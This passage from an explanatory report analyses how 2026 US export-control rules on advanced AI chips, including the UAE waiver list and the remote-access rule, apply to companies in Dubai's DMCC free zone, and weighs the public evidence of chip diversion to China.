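The waiver covers advanced chips and the servers that contain them, but only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The licence requirement for everyone else also covers transfers inside the UAE, so a DMCC company that sells a controlled chip to another company in the same tower may need a US licence.

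Government agencies and the eight US companies, but not G42 and Core42, can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing exception for certain military items, satellites and industrial technology. BIS's approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS expects both to become US companies by then. If they don't, they will have to apply to stay on the list. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) gives the deadline as 10 April, but the rule itself sets 6 April. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor that is not on the list.

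BIS had added no names by late August, according to a copy of its *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). BIS expected the whole rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. That figure probably understates the effect on chips, because one application can cover a very large order. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article in the online law and national security journal Just Security.

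### A listed US company with an office in JLT

If Oracle or Microsoft had an office in JLT, that office could receive advanced chips without a licence, because the approval covers the parent company and its subsidiaries, whether or not they are in a free zone.

The waiver would not cover everything the office did with the chips. If it supplied them to an unlisted customer in Dubai, the customer would be an end user and the supplier would need a licence. Sending them to another country would be a re-export, subject to the rules for that destination. Listed companies must still comply with BIS's separate controls on particular uses and users, such as those for companies on the Entity List.

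None of the companies that DMCC names as AI Centre members is on Supplement No. 8. AMD is American, but it is not one of the eight US companies. As the rule is worded, AMD's Dubai office would need a licence, or some other exception, to receive one of the company's own controlled chips.

### An unlisted start-up

A DMCC start-up that is not on the list needs a licence for these chips, even if all its owners are Emirati. The full title of Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes chip access as "limited to approved entities". It is unclear whether DMCC, a public authority, counts as a government agency. Even if it did, its approved status would not extend to the companies it licenses.

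The start-up could ask BIS to add it to the list. *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, a note from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, confirms that other private companies in the UAE can apply this way. The US Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

BIS says it will consider the compliance capabilities and track record of applicants for Strategic Trade Authorization. If it applies the same test to chips, a new company with a shared desk will probably struggle to qualify. Few start-ups would have much reason to try, since they can rent computing power from a cloud provider instead.

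A DMCC trading company, by contrast, may want to sell chips without using them. The waiver's conditions concern the final recipient and the end users, not the purchaser or any intermediary, so an unlisted trader could lawfully take part in a sale to a listed company. This is an ordinary commercial role, but it means that knowing the immediate customer is not enough for a supplier. Egan and colleagues advise exporters to verify every end user.

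### A subsidiary of a Chinese company

US rules are stricter for a DMCC company with a Chinese parent. The US requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement dates from November 2023. It also covers companies with parents in Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and Hong Kong counts as part of China under the rule.

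BIS issued the guidance in May 2026 because exporters had asked whether the requirement for Chinese companies still applied. They were unsure because this older requirement had become part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration adopted in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. BIS answered that it was still enforcing the requirement for Chinese companies.

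Many of DMCC's Chinese members probably fall under this requirement, but DMCC's count does not show how many. The requirement depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on its owners' nationality. It might not cover a company that a Chinese citizen founded in Dubai with no parent company in China. That company would still need a licence as an unlisted recipient in the UAE, so the distinction matters more in countries with looser rules.

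If the parent is on the Entity List, as Hikvision is, the subsidiary may face wider restrictions. BIS adopted a rule extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended it for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. With the rule in force, a DMCC company could face the same restrictions as its listed parent without being listed itself.

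### Renting computing power from a data centre

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not have bought them. BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

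BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrowed this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or the other countries concerned. The rule applies worldwide. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control.

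The threshold is a total processing performance (BIS's measure of computing speed) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly the combined speed of 750 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The combined capacity of linked data centres counts towards the threshold.

The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later provides computing power above the threshold to Chinese customers, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

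For DMCC's members, the effect depends mainly on scale. A small Chinese subsidiary in JLT can probably still rent enough computing power to build and run an ordinary product. One that wanted to train a large model for its parent could push a data centre over the threshold for needing a licence. The subsidiary could do this from a shared desk, so the absence of data centres in DMCC's towers is little reassurance.

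The new control probably applies to G42 and the eight US companies too. In July, BIS warned that being listed in Supplement No. 8 does not override the controls in part 744 of its regulations, and the remote-access control is in that part. An Emirati data centre could therefore buy chips without a licence for most purposes but still need one to serve large Chinese customers.

The November rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The UAE is not one of the five, but unlisted recipients there already needed a licence, so its omission does not show that BIS considers it low-risk. BIS said the new requirement adds to existing ones, so the July conditions for the UAE appear to remain in place.

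### The UAE's own export controls

The UAE has its own export-control law, Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021, which requires permits for trade in certain sensitive goods. A UAE permit does not replace a US licence, so a Dubai company re-exporting a controlled American chip could need both.

BIS called the UAE a "regional leader" in strategic trade controls when it explained the July rule. It listed military equipment, chemical, biological, missile and nuclear items, and "other sensitive items" among the goods covered, but did not mention AI chips. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE and says it works with the authorities there to stop illicit buyers from exploiting the country's transport links.

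These statements are useful evidence that the two governments cooperate, but BIS made them while justifying a concession to the UAE. It gave no figures for inspections, seizures or refused permits, which would be better evidence of how well the system works. It is also unclear how often anyone inspects goods that pass through a free zone such as DMCC.

### The dispute over the July rule and China

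Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that earlier US administrations had refused the UAE such access because they feared that advanced technology would leak to China. The Commerce Department justified granting it by citing the UAE's support in the war against Iran and its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East.

Just Security published one of the more detailed criticisms later in July. Earlier shipments to the Gulf had come with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the US government could use export licences to limit Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres. Those conditions ended once G42 no longer needed licences. The critics also pointed to G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei and argued that the UAE had made no new security commitments in return.

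The critics' argument about remote access was strong when they made it. The November rule has since addressed much of their concern, at least for large Chinese customers and if BIS enforces it. The rule does not cover smaller-scale use, and BIS does not mention in its summary restoring the security conditions attached to G42's earlier licences. On those conditions, the critics still seem right that the US government has less oversight than before.

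But their case is mainly about G42 and very large data centres, and has limited bearing on DMCC. The July rule did not make it easier for an unlisted free-zone company to obtain advanced chips. The indirect effect is harder to judge. If the rule brings many more chips into the UAE, there will be more to divert, but most of them will probably be in data centres run by a few large companies that the US government can easily identify.

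### Evidence of actual diversion

The most direct public link between JLT and US export enforcement is the Entity List, which in early 2024 had four entries with JLT addresses: Frontier Services Group, I Jet Global DMCC, NAR Technologies and Trojans. A JLT address suggests, but does not prove, that a company is registered with DMCC.

These entries are weak evidence about AI chips, because a listing shows only that BIS saw a risk in supplying a company, and that risk may have nothing to do with chips. The list includes Afghan construction companies and Belarusian aircraft repair plants, some of them added years before the United States began to control AI chips in 2022. BIS also revises the list regularly, so the 2024 entries may not match the current list.

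More recent additions suggest that the UAE is still a concern, but not the main one. Of the 29 entries in BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published that October, 19 were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the UAE.

Press reporting gives more detail about chips but less about companies. In January 2025 Reuters, citing an unnamed source, named the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore as countries from which smugglers were sending AI chips to China. The report is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it did not identify a free zone.

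The best-documented re-export routes are outside Dubai. C4ADS (2026), a US research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in the seven months to January 2026.

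C4ADS relied largely on Southeast Asian trade data and Chinese government records, so it was much more likely to find routes through Southeast Asia than through the Gulf. It also said that its findings almost certainly understate the total. The study is good evidence that diversion happens. It documented no route through Dubai, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

C4ADS also found that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has a complicated ownership structure that may include people with ties to China, although C4ADS did not establish those ties. This finding is more relevant to free zones because it shows how hard it can be to apply a rule that depends on who ultimately controls a company, even a very large one.

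No public prosecution, news report or study appears to tie a DMCC company to diverting AI chips. A company that had successfully diverted chips would have tried to leave few public traces, and researchers do not seem to have published a study of Gulf trade records comparable to the one for Southeast Asia.
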